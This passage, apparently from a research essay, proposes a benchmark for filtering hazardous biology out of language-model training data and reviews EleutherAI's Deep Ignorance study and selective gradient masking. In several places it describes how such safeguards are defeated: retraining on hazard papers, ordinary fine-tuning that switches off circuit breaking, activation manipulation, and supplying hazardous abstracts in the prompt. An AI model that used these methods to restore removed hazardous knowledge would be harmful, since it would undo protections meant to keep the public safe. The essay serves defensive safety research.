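Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the team tested whether people could restore the missing knowledge this way. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on the forget domain. On ordinary tests, the two methods performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the hazard exam and filtering slightly better on the cloze test.

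The team retrained each model on WMDP's hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and repeated this four times per model. Every model's hazard score rose. The circuit-broken model returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of retraining, while the filtered models were still below it at the end. EleutherAI lists ten earlier studies that retrained models in similar ways, none for more than 3,000 steps.

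The team also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model for its own purposes. The filtered models' hazard scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. A user could therefore disable circuit breaking in an open-weight model by accident.

In a test added to the conference version, the EleutherAI team retrained models on the 80,000 annealing documents that ModernBERT had rated most hazardous. These documents restored less knowledge than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, so the papers were the harder test. The team expects the difference would be smaller for someone who had all the removed text rather than a selection.

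Filtering did less well against one other kind of attack, in which the attacker directly manipulates the model's internal activity while it answers. The attack raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard exam but not on the cloze test. The team suspects that it helped the models guess well without teaching them any biology.

These results show that the filtered models resist retraining, but not that they are immune to it. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of each model's original training data, and EleutherAI admits that anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can almost certainly run thousands. The argument for filtering depends on hazardous data being scarce. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to develop, and collecting truly dangerous text would take more expertise. EleutherAI doesn't know how much of that text an attacker would need, so it is unclear how much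 protection the scarcity provides.

### Hazardous information in the prompt

A model can also get information from its prompt, for instance when a search tool pastes in a web page. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's hazard-related papers. Each model answered the questions twice, once with the relevant abstract in its prompt and once without.

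The filtered models scored close to chance when answering from memory, but according to EleutherAI, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract to read. The filter had kept specific facts out of the models but left them able to understand a biology paper. One would expect this from a filter that preserves general ability, and it is hard to see how a filter could prevent it without also making a model worse at reading science.

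Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But when the team retrained the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed. EleutherAI points out that a person with a search tool could often find the information without the model's help, so a model that merely repeats what it has retrieved may add little danger. A filtered model's ability to use information it is given could even be useful if the model is closed, because the company could keep a database of sensitive biology and let the model search it only for trusted users.

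The team also added false information in the annealing phase, hoping to make relearning harder. They had Claude rewrite the hazard-related papers with the facts wrong, then added these versions to the filtered training text. They found no convincing evidence that this worked. Relearning was slightly slower on the exam, but the false papers often raised the models' hazard scores on the other tests. The team speculates that the models picked up enough of the subject's style from these papers to guess better. Trying to improve on a filter by adding text may therefore raise hazard scores instead.

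### How close this comes to a shared benchmark

Most of what a benchmark needs to hold fixed already exists. EleutherAI has published the training text and the code for filtering and testing, and it used the same hyperparameters for every model. As a precaution, it withheld the removed documents and redacted parts of its prompts, including the criteria that Llama used to label documents and keywords as hazardous. The download page for the baseline model, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists 18 released models. Those from the pretraining phase have 101 saved checkpoints each, and those from annealing have 11. Another group could therefore train one model with its own filter and compare it with the existing baseline, without retraining the baseline.

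All the filters in Deep Ignorance start from the same keyword list, so the results can't show whether a competing approach would have done better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried one such approach, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They found that this suppressed the unwanted knowledge equally well with less harm to other knowledge. But they were filtering out medical knowledge, and their headline result is that their largest models learned it 7,000 times less efficiently for a given amount of computation, which can't be converted into points on EleutherAI's hazard exam.

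EleutherAI also trained only one model for each filter setting. The error bars in the study's charts come from repeating the attacks on a finished model, so they don't reflect how much two models would differ if trained on the same data from different random starting values.

Finally, the study filtered for only one hazardous subject. The team also examined filters for toxic and generally harmful text, using a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had built. Those filters gave little extra resistance to retraining and made the model easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. EleutherAI suggests that filtering works against precise knowledge, which appears in only a small fraction of documents, and fails against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If so, the method should also work for parts of chemistry, but perhaps less well for hacking,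 because much of the relevant knowledge is also ordinary programming.

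## Choosing the corpus and the knowledge to remove

The organisers of a hazard-filter contest first have to choose a pool of text and a forget domain. The pool must contain enough text about the forget domain for an unfiltered model to learn it. Rathi and Radford wanted to test filters for medical knowledge, and in early experiments they trained models on FineWeb, Hugging Face's large collection of cleaned web pages. Even their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did poorly on the relevant tests, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu to give the models enough biomedical text. Their smaller models were still too weak for the question-and-answer tests, so they judged these models only by their loss on medical, biological and other academic writing.

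### How much of the subject the pool needs

A filter can usefully lower the baseline's score only as far as chance level. On its main hazard exam, EleutherAI's baseline scored 43%, which is 18 points above chance, and the filters removed 6 to 9 of those points. If a baseline trained on another pool scored 27%, a perfect filter would lower the score by only 2 points, or about 17 questions out of 868, and a drop that small could easily occur by luck.

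EleutherAI's filtering results allow a rough estimate of how much text on the forget domain a model needs. Its most selective filter removed 0.94% of the web documents. If the forget domain makes up about that share of the corpus, and its documents are of average length, a model would see about 77 million tokens on the domain at DataComp-LM's smallest scale and about 2.6 billion at its largest. EleutherAI's baseline would have seen about 4.7 billion in its main training phase, before further training on a mixture with extra scientific papers, and it was still fairly weak. Organisers who rely on web text alone should therefore expect to need a large training run. They should also publish the baseline's hazard score before accepting entries, and drop any model size that scores close to chance.

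### The open corpora

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares about a dozen open corpora by size and by whether they are raw or filtered. Two later candidate corpora come from the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo series of fully open models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the training mix for OLMo 2, and *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces part of a newer collection, Dolma 3.

| Corpus | Tokens | Condition | Contents |
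|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion | Raw | Web pages, 2013 to 2022 |
| RedPajama-V2 | 124 trillion | Mostly raw | Web pages in five languages, 2014 to 2023 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | Filtered | Web pages |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | Filtered for educational value | Web pages |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | Filtered for quality | Web pages |
| OLMo 2 Mix 1124 | About 4 trillion | Filtered | DCLM-Baseline plus academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia |
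| Dolma 3 Dolmino | 2.2 trillion | Selected, partly machine-written | Includes mathematics, code, and questions with answers |

The token counts are not strictly comparable, because projects split text into tokens differently and Weber and colleagues estimated theirs from a sample of 100 million documents.

DCLM-Pool's document identifiers let two groups check that they are talking about the same document. According to *DataComp-LM*, each document comes with its record number in Common Crawl's archive, its web address, the crawl date and a digest (a short code, computed from the content, that changes if the content does). The released fields don't include quality scores, so anyone who wants them has to compute them.

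Weber and colleagues published 46 quality signals for each document in a 50-trillion-token part of RedPajama-V2, such as the share of words in capitals, the amount of repetition and the similarity to Wikipedia. The signals about content count obscene words and flag websites on a blocklist, so none would pick out a paper on virus transmission. An organiser could add a hazard score in the same format.

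The weakness of RedPajama-V2 is that it uses the plain text extracted by Common Crawl, which often includes menus and other boilerplate. When *DataComp-LM* compared extraction methods using the same cleaning rules and training recipe, this text gave a CORE score of 20.7, against 24.1 for the method used in DCLM-Pool. If a pool weakens every model, even the unfiltered model learns less hazardous knowledge, so there is less for a filter to prevent.

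The OLMo 2 mix is attractive mainly because it sets aside a fixed share for scientific papers, which none of the web-only corpora do. It adds two collections of papers to DCLM-Baseline, one of general academic work and one from the preprint server arXiv. Additions like these can lower general scores a little. In one *DataComp-LM* experiment, replacing a third of DCLM-Baseline with books, papers, code and reference works reduced CORE from 31.1 to 29.9. A drop like this would not bias a contest between hazard filters, because the baseline and every entry would start from the same mix.

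Dolma 3 is newer and would be closer to current practice. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining phase of a 7B Olmo model, which is probably Olmo 3, since the 7B version of OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion. The Dolmino part of the collection is for a later phase, and *Olmo 3* used only 100 billion of its tokens. One Dolmino component consists of 370 million flashcards made from Reddit posts, averaging 58 tokens each. EleutherAI's keyword list requires two matches, so it could easily miss a flashcard that states one hazardous fact. Dolmino would make a good second test of a filter built from research papers, but using it as the only pool would make the results depend heavily on an unusual format.

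The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text, would be most useful as a supplement. Rathi and Radford used its biomedical articles from PubMed both to pretrain their classifiers and to retrain finished models on medicine. Organisers who add these articles to the pool would have to hold back the ones they plan to use in retraining tests.

DCLM-Baseline with a fixed portion of scientific papers looks like the best choice, provided the organisers carry over the identifiers from DCLM-Pool. EleutherAI's published training data is already close to this mix and has the large advantage that a trained baseline exists.

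### Quality filter first

DCLM-Baseline has already been through a quality filter, so any hazard filter applied to it runs second. The alternative is to give entrants the raw pool and apply the quality filter after their hazard filters.

If the quality filter removes every document below a fixed score and the hazard filter removes every document above a fixed score, the same documents survive whichever filter runs first. But DataComp-LM's quality filter keeps the top 10% of the documents it receives, so the order affects the result. Suppose 40 of 1,000 documents are hazardous, 10 of those 40 are among the top 100 by quality score, and the hazard filter is perfect. Running the quality filter first leaves 90 documents, while running the hazard filter first leaves 96.

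- If the quality filter runs first, it keeps 100 documents and the hazard filter removes 10. The remaining 90 were all in the baseline's training set.
- If the hazard filter runs first, 960 documents remain and the quality filter keeps 96. Six of them were not good enough for the baseline's training set.

In the second case, the model differs from the baseline because its training data lacks the 10 removed documents and includes the 6 worse ones. Running the quality filter first avoids adding the worse documents. The organisers still have to fill the token budget after hazard filtering, but they can use text that passed the same quality test.

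Deduplication can cause a similar problem. Suppose two pages are nearly identical, but only one includes a paragraph that the hazard filter detects. If the hazard filter runs first, the other page remains. If deduplication runs first and keeps the page with that paragraph, the hazard filter then removes it and neither page is left. If the pool is deduplicated once, before the contest opens, every entrant starts with the same pages.

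A more serious problem arises if entrants can choose their own quality filters, because these have much larger effects than hazard filters. *DataComp-LM* trained two 7B models with the same settings, one on text cleaned with simple rules and the other on text that had also passed the fastText quality filter. The first scored 25.5% on MMLU, which is about chance, and the second scored 38.3%. EleutherAI's strong hazard filter lowered MMLU by only 1.7 points. Differences in quality filtering would therefore hide the side effects of hazard filtering that the organisers wanted to measure. An entrant could even get an excellent hazard score by doing the quality filtering badly, because the model would learn almost nothing from the corpus, including virology.

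Filtering the raw pool would also take a lot of compute. The pool at DataComp-LM's largest scale holds roughly 13 billion documents, about 32 times as many as EleutherAI filtered. At the same speed, one pass of EleutherAI's two-stage filter would take over 90,000 chip-hours, while training the model takes 7,300.

Still, it is reasonable to start from raw text, as developers do. A contest on raw text would measure how well a whole data pipeline works, including whether a hazard filter can handle broken pages and mixed languages. A company choosing a pipeline might care more about that than about the effect of one component. Such a contest would make sense as a separate track with its own ranking.

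Filtering for quality first also has a drawback, because the results then apply only to the kind of text the quality filter keeps. Weber and colleagues trained small models on differently filtered versions of RedPajama-V2 and tested them on Paloma, a collection covering many kinds of writing. They measured perplexity, a score that rises with the loss. Of all the corpora they tried at that model size, one unfiltered snapshot of the web gave the best perplexity, 31.1. Removing near-duplicates from that snapshot and applying a standard set of quality rules raised the average benchmark score from 36.4 to 37.6, but worsened the perplexity to 34.5. Weber and colleagues think the breadth of Paloma partly explains this. The result suggests that quality filters discard some specialised or unusual writing, which could include hazardous material. A hazard filter might therefore do well on DCLM-Baseline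 and less well after a different quality filter. The organisers could check by rerunning the leading entries on FineWeb-Edu.

### Real hazards

The knowledge that developers worry about, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, is risky to use as the forget domain in an open contest, although it is the obvious choice and a good result would need little interpretation. The contest has to publish its definitions, examples and test questions, and each of these would help someone looking for the dangerous material. EleutherAI held back its labelling criteria even with proxy biology. Publishing the filtered datasets, as DataComp-LM asks, would also expose the removed documents.

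Model size is another obstacle. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. A small model might fail a test of weapons expertise regardless of its training data, which would make every filter appear to work perfectly. Real hazards are therefore better suited to private tests, in which a government institute or a developer trains a large model on data screened by a promising filter and reports only the scores.

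### Proxy biology

Proxy biology is much easier to share. WMDP already provides an exam and two labelled sets of papers, and EleutherAI's results give new entrants a baseline. The exam's questions fall into six categories, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the genetic engineering of viruses. These topics are close enough to the real subject that a filter that cannot remove them is unlikely to be much use against bioweapons.

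WMDP's labels have gaps. The hazard-related set includes the papers its developers used to write the exam questions, but they have not said which question came from which paper. The general biology set leaves out papers that match keywords from the exam topics. This keeps the two sets apart, but it probably removes many borderline papers, such as an ordinary vaccine study that uses the same laboratory methods as riskier work. A classifier can therefore look very precise on WMDP's papers and still misclassify many borderline documents in a real corpus.

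A filter built for one hazard will let others through. EleutherAI was building a biology filter, so it correctly used WMDP's papers on offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep when training its classifier. Organisers therefore have to name a single forget domain or run a separate contest for each domain.

The exam mostly tests factual recall. EleutherAI acknowledges that helping with a real biological attack may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model that fails the exam probably lacks some of the necessary knowledge, but the exam can't measure how much less the model would help an attacker.

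### A harmless stand-in

Using medical knowledge avoids most of the secrecy that hazardous content requires, because anyone can publish the labels, read the discarded pages and argue about mistakes. There are also many tests of medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford used questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. There is enough medical text for a fairly small model to learn something from it, so more groups can afford to take part in the contest.

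The boundary of the subject still needs to be defined carefully. Rathi and Radford wanted their models to forget medicine but keep biology, and counted MMLU's virology questions as medicine. They took their medical test articles from PubMed, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove the ones that were not really medical. Contest organisers would need to publish a definition with examples of difficult cases, such as a news report about an outbreak or a biochemistry lecture that mentions a drug.

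It is unclear whether a filter that succeeds on medicine would also succeed on hazardous biology, and neither EleutherAI nor Rathi and Radford tested this. Medical facts appear on very many web pages, so a filter that misses a small share of them leaves the model many chances to learn those facts. Hazardous facts are rarer, which should make it easier to keep them all out. But a single missed paper might contain everything the model needs on some narrow topic.

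Labelling is probably easier for medicine. Rathi and Radford labelled individual words using a tool that finds patterns in a language model's internal activity, and they warn that these patterns may not be varied enough for harder subjects. They also relied on labelling models far more capable than the ones they trained. The developer of a leading model might not have a more capable one to label its data.

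Organisers could test whether results on medicine predict results on proxy biology. They could build a medical and a proxy-biology version of each of half a dozen filtering methods, train models on the same pool with the same recipe, and check whether the methods rank similarly in both domains. If they do, medicine could serve as an inexpensive qualifying round. Until someone runs this experiment, proxy biology should be the main forget domain, because a good medical result may be weak evidence about the filter a developer needs. It is also uncertain, though less so, whether results on proxy biology carry over to real hazards, and only private tests could settle that.

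### What an exact rerun requires

An earlier attempt to copy a training set shows the problems that missing details can cause. Meta described each of the seven data sources for its first LLaMA models in about a paragraph. Weber and colleagues tried to rebuild the dataset from these descriptions as RedPajama-V1, but had to guess which web crawls Meta had used and how it had trained its quality classifier. They then trained a 7B model on a supercomputer whose older chips forced them to use a different number format and a lower learning rate. Their model scored 4.1 points below Meta's on HELM, a suite of general tests. They suspect that both the data and the training setup contributed, but they can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

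For a hazard-filter benchmark, the organisers and entrants between them should publish:

- the version of the corpus, as a list of document identifiers and digests
- the software and settings for text extraction, cleaning, deduplication and quality filtering
- the tokeniser, which is the program that splits text into tokens (DataComp-LM uses one called GPT-NeoX)
- the exact order in which the model sees the training text, including any repeated documents
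- the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the model's starting values and the shuffling of the data
- the training code, hyperparameters, software versions and type of chip
- the hazard filter's code, weights and threshold, as far as the rules on sensitive material allow
- checkpoints, meaning copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

A version number alone does not fix a corpus's contents, because documents may be removed later. Weber and colleagues withdrew a collection of books from RedPajama-V1 over copyright. Common Crawl honours deletion requests, and DCLM-Pool, the corpus from *DataComp-LM*, is set up so that the same deletions can be made there. Organisers should also honour these requests, so they cannot promise that every document will stay available. They can keep a public log of deletions and retrain the baseline if enough documents are lost to matter.

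The order of the text is hard to control because DataComp-LM's software packs documents end to end into sequences of 2,048 tokens and shuffles the sequences. If a filter removes one document, the text packed after it moves up, so those sequences start and end in different places. Two models with identical seeds can then differ for reasons that have little to do with the missing document. The organisers could limit this by filling each gap with text of the same length from a shared reserve that the entrant's filter has also checked. All the other sequences would stay the same.

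Checkpoints let people compare a rerun with the original model at each stage instead of only at the end, which helps them find where the rerun went wrong. They also greatly reduce the training that some experiments need. Another group could test a filter on EleutherAI's final training phase alone by starting from a checkpoint saved just before it, which would take 50 billion tokens of training instead of 550 billion. The group would have to choose its checkpoint carefully, because one from the unfiltered run already has any knowledge of the forget domain that it gained from the first 500 billion tokens.

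## Which methods a fixed recipe can admit

An exact rerun is only possible if everyone uses the same training code, so DataComp-LM's rules don't let entrants change it. This works for filters that leave documents out of the training set. It rules out some newer methods that keep the hazardous text and control what the model learns from it, including one that may be less affected by mislabelled text than filtering is.

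### Document filters

A keyword list like EleutherAI's is the simplest document filter, but it ignores context. A small classifier learns from labelled examples and can take the surrounding words into account. A large language model doesn't need labelled examples. The developer writes a definition of the forget domain and asks the model whether each document meets it. This is slow, but the developer can change the definition without retraining a model.

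All of these methods fit DataComp-LM's rules. Each one produces a smaller set of documents, which the official script tokenises and the official code trains on.

Document filters share a weakness because they must keep or remove a whole document. Rathi and Radford give the example of a web article about growing vegetables without soil, which is mostly about saving water but mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A document filter for medical content must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article.

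The existing rules allow a partial remedy. *DataComp-LM* provides modifiers, tools that can change a document's text or split it into several documents. An entrant could cut the sentence about bacteria and turn the text on either side into two separate documents. This is better than joining the two halves, which would train the model to predict the text after the gap as if it directly followed the text before it. The training code already marks the boundary between documents with a special token. Neither EleutherAI nor Rathi and Radford tested this approach on hazardous or medical text.

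### Filtering individual tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the whole document, but the training code skips the flagged tokens when it calculates the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In token removal, the code also replaces each flagged token with a special "hidden" token before the model reads it. Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the flagged words because it reads them as context for later tokens. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the sentences.

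Neither version is possible under DataComp-LM's rules, because the official code calculates the loss on every token. An entrant could use a modifier to replace the flagged text with a placeholder word, but without loss masking the model would learn to write the placeholder. *DataComp-LM* describes RHO-1, a method that skips the loss on low-quality tokens, as changing what the model is trained to do rather than filtering the dataset.

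A small addition to the official code would solve the problem. Each entrant could submit a file listing the tokens to skip, and those with document filters would leave it empty. Everyone would still use the same code. The organisers would have to decide whether the average loss for a batch of text counts the skipped tokens, because this affects the size of the updates to the model. The official tokeniser would also need a hidden token for entrants who prefer to remove tokens.

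The exception for token filters seems worth making. The entrant supplies only labels, so a token filter is still a decision about data, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that banning token filters might exclude the best entries.

### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, requires much larger changes. The developer trains the model on the unwanted text while trying to confine what it learns from that text to a small group of parameters, then deletes those parameters.

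The method depends on the structure of a transformer, the usual type of language model, which is a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. SGTM works as follows:

1. The developer reserves some heads and hidden units in every block for the forget domain. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
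2. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups: text it is confident belongs to the forget domain, text it is confident does not, and everything else.
3. For text in the forget domain, the training code calculates the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss. It then sets the gradient to zero for every parameter outside the reserved group, so only the reserved parameters change.
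4. For text that is confidently outside the forget domain, the code switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. For everything else, training proceeds normally and can change any parameter.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The main attraction is that hazardous documents the classifier misses should still mostly change the reserved parameters, an effect researchers call absorption. These documents fall into the "everything else" group, where they could change the whole model, but by then the reserved parameters already handle similar text.

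Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget domain. They gave the trained model new text without masking and measured how strongly the text would change each part of the model. Spanish text mainly affected the reserved parameters, which supports the idea of absorption. But it affected the other parameters almost as strongly as English text did, and the researchers acknowledge that the size of the changes may not fully explain why the method works.

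Their measure of leakage is more convincing. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. On this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model tested, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

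The team also simulated classifiers with many combinations of missed Spanish and false alarms. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all of it, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught 40% to 80%. EleutherAI's keyword list might fall in that range on web text, where its recall is unknown. But SGTM usually did worse on English. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the final SGTM model was about as good at English as the filtered model was four-fifths of the way through training.

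Spanish is an unusually easy test of absorption because it shares so little vocabulary with English. The researchers also chose the unlabelled stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a paper on crop disease that also describes a hazardous technique. Such documents might not activate the reserved parameters in the same way.

The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's automatic topic labels, which put 3.7% of the tokens under biology. These labels had natural errors, since an article labelled as something else can still contain biology. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on neighbouring sciences.

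To convert each model's loss into an amount of compute, they trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted the curve loss = αC^(−β), where C is the training compute and α and β are constants. The curve gives the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach a given loss. A penalty of 95% means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered model's loss with 95% less compute. A good filter produces a high penalty on biology but not on anything else.

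| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The biology column understates the difference between the methods. A 95% penalty leaves the model with about a twentieth of the baseline's compute for learning biology, while a 99% penalty leaves about a hundredth. SGTM also preserved much more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. But the weak filter preserved far more still, and both filters did better on general knowledge. (Shilov and colleagues put SGTM's penalty on general knowledge at 5% in one place and 6% in another.)

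The claim that SGTM offers a better trade-off comes from comparing models throughout training. At the same loss on the knowledge to be kept, the SGTM model had the higher loss on biology. A contest would normally compare finished models, and the choice between the finished SGTM and weak-filter models depends on how much harmless science one would give up to remove more biology.

SGTM was about as hard to undo as filtering. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered baseline, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the weakly filtered one. A model treated with RMU, which tries to erase knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. Part of SGTM's resistance could have arisen because the SGTM model was slightly worse overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about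 the same level of general knowledge, it took about as long to catch up as the weakly filtered one.

These experiments show that the method works in small models. The largest had less than 4% as many parameters as EleutherAI's and was too weak for the team to test on hazardous-biology questions.

### A separate track for methods that change training

The best argument for admitting SGTM is that developers care about the finished model's knowledge, whichever method they use. The winner of a contest limited to filters might be worse than an available alternative without anyone finding out. SGTM can also produce two models from one training run: a full version for vetted users and a stripped version for everyone else. So far this works only moderately well. With the standard settings, even the full model was poor at biology, with an 85% penalty. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% for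 the full model and 88% for the stripped one, so the full model was more useful but the stripped one kept more biology than under the standard settings.

However, admitting SGTM to the main contest would undermine the reason for fixing the recipe. Entrants would choose how many heads and hidden units to reserve, which parameters to mask and how much text to treat as confidently harmless, so a high score could come from good labels or from good tuning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows how far these choices can go. It applies a related method to reinforcement learning, using two small sets of added parameters, one to keep and one to discard. When the training code detects unwanted behaviour, it blocks the update to the set that will be kept. It also doubles the update to the other set to keep the overall strength of training the same, a change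 no entrant could make under a fixed recipe.

SGTM also complicates testing. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises its loss even if it has lost little knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in both the SGTM and filtered models by training a small adjustment for each word in the vocabulary, using text from the forget and retain domains. DataComp-LM's ban on changing the evaluation code would rule out this correction, but without it, the loss on the forget domain could overstate how much knowledge SGTM removed.

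SGTM also carries a security risk, because the group training the model has to train on the hazardous documents, whereas filtering lets it discard them first. Anyone who obtained a copy of the model before the final deletion would have a version that still contains the hazardous knowledge. This hardly matters if the forget domain is medicine, but it would matter a great deal for real weapons knowledge.

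A separate track with one official version of SGTM would avoid most of these problems. The organisers would fix the settings, and entrants would submit only their labels. The organisers could then use the same labels for document removal, loss masking and SGTM to see whether the best labels for one method are also the best for the others. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER, which adds its own training steps, could be added on the same terms. The organisers would first have to find SGTM settings that work in models with billions of parameters, so this track should probably open later than the main contest.

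### Filling the token budget

How easily other text can replace what a filter removes depends on the size of the pool. For example, a filter might remove 8% of documents, about the share that EleutherAI's keyword list removed. We assume these documents are of average length.

At the 7B-1x scale in *DataComp-LM*, the pool is about 57 times the training budget of 138 billion tokens before filtering and 52 times after. The filter removes about 11 billion tokens that the model would otherwise have trained on, and unused text from the pool replaces all of them.

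If the whole corpus has only 138 billion tokens, the filter leaves 127 billion, and the model has to train on 11 billion of them twice, or about 9% of the remaining text. This much repetition probably does little harm. EleutherAI's filtered models were also trained on some documents twice, and their general scores barely changed. If a filter removed half the corpus, the model would have to train on all the remaining text twice, and the harm from careless filtering would be easier to see.

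Quality filtering removes most of the large reserve. DCLM-Baseline keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in the full pool, or 1.6%. The same share of the 7B-1x pool is 124 billion tokens, which is less than the model needs even before a hazard filter removes anything. Organisers who start from quality-filtered text should therefore offer all of DCLM-Baseline at every scale. At 7B-1x, an entrant could then discard 96% of it before the model had to repeat a document.

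Such a large reserve makes filters easy to compare, but it hides the difficulty developers face in replacing the text a filter removes. Reflection AI trained Beam on over six times as many tokens as DCLM-Baseline contains, and a company working at that scale can't assume that good replacement text is available. The organisers should publish the share of tokens that each filter removes. They could also retrain the leading entries on a fixed corpus of 138 billion tokens, so that training with an overly broad filter would require repeating text.

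The replacement text also affects the hazard score. Suppose 1% of the tokens are hazardous and a filter catches 80% of them. The baseline trains on 1.38 billion hazardous tokens. The filter would leave 276 million of these, and hazardous material it missed in the replacement text would bring the total to about 300 million for both corpora. With the large pool, the extra 24 million tokens come from new documents and may contain new facts, but with the small corpus they repeat facts from earlier in training.

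Equal training budgets slightly favour document filters on general ability. In this example, the unfiltered model trains on 127 billion tokens that the filter would have kept and 11 billion that it would have removed, while the filtered model trains on 138 billion tokens of the kind the filter keeps. This helps explain the negative penalties in the Wikipedia experiment, where Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps. However, the weak filter freed less than 4% of the budget, so the extra text may not account for the whole 10% gain. In their Spanish experiments, they trained each model once on whatever the filter left, so the filtered models got less training in total. Results under these two rules are not directly comparable.

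For a contest, equal budgets are the better rule, because a developer who filters a corpus will also want to use the computing power that filtering frees. But the organisers have to define which tokens count towards the budget. A model with 8% of its tokens masked still processes all 138 billion but learns to predict only 127 billion. Giving it 138 billion unmasked tokens would mean processing 150 billion, which takes about 9% more computing power. Counting every token the model processes keeps computing power equal, and the organisers can also report the number of unmasked tokens.

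### Charging for the filter's own compute

DataComp-LM does not limit how much compute an entrant can use for filtering. A well-funded group could use a large language model to assess every document and beat a filter that needs less compute and that more developers could use.

The compute needed to run a classifier can be estimated from the compute needed for training, which *DataComp-LM* puts at 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. About a third of this is for running the model, and the rest is for calculating the gradients. Scoring text only requires running the classifier, so a classifier with P parameters takes roughly 2 × P × T operations to score T tokens. A hazard filter only has to score enough of the pool to supply the number of tokens needed for training. If it removes 8% of what it scores, it has to score about 150 billion tokens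 at the 7B-1x scale and 8.9 billion at the smallest scale.

The table shows the compute used for filtering as a share of the compute used to train the model. ModernBERT-Large, the classifier in EleutherAI's filter, has 395 million parameters.

| Filter | Smallest scale (412 million parameters) | 7B-1x scale (6.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large on every document | 35% | 2% |
| 9-billion-parameter model on every document | 800% | 47% |
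| The same model on the 5% that a keyword list flags | 40% | 2.4% |

Rathi and Radford faced this problem with a 9-billion-parameter model that they used to find medical tokens. They judged it too expensive to run on their whole corpus, so they used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on the labels. The small classifier had 224 million parameters and an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, against 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Counting compute against a method would encourage more work of this kind.

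A benchmark could account for a filter's compute by subtracting it from the training budget. At 7B-1x, an entrant who ran the 9-billion-parameter model on every document would lose nearly half the training tokens. But less training reduces a model's knowledge of everything, including the forget domain, so wasting compute on the filter would improve the hazard score.

Limiting a filter's compute to a fixed percentage of training compute would also work badly. A 5% limit would allow ModernBERT-Large at the 7B-1x scale and ban it at the smallest scale, although the filter is the same and would take a developer of a large model very little compute to run.

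A limit on operations per token of text filtered would apply equally at every scale. With a limit of one billion, an entrant could run ModernBERT-Large, which needs about 0.8 billion operations per token, on every document. The 9-billion-parameter model needs about 18 billion, so an entrant could run it on only one document in eighteen and would have to select those documents with a method that uses less compute. Entrants should also report chip-hours, because operation counts can leave out a large part of the computing time, as they did for EleutherAI's filter.

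The limit should exclude the compute used to build the filter, since a developer builds it only once. That compute can be large compared with a training run in a small contest. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier's underlying language model from scratch, which by the same formula took at least 2.4 × 10^19 operations, more than the 2.0 × 10^19 needed to train a model at DataComp-LM's smallest scale. Entrants should report the compute used to build their filter separately, and a group that reuses someone else's classifier should report the compute originally used to build it.

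## Measuring what was removed and what was kept

After training a model on each entry's data, the organisers have to test what it has learned. The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the biology part of WMDP, the public exam that EleutherAI used. A model can score well on it without having learned much biology, so the organisers need to choose and score the questions carefully. They also need to test for the knowledge that a filter should leave intact.

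### What WMDP asks

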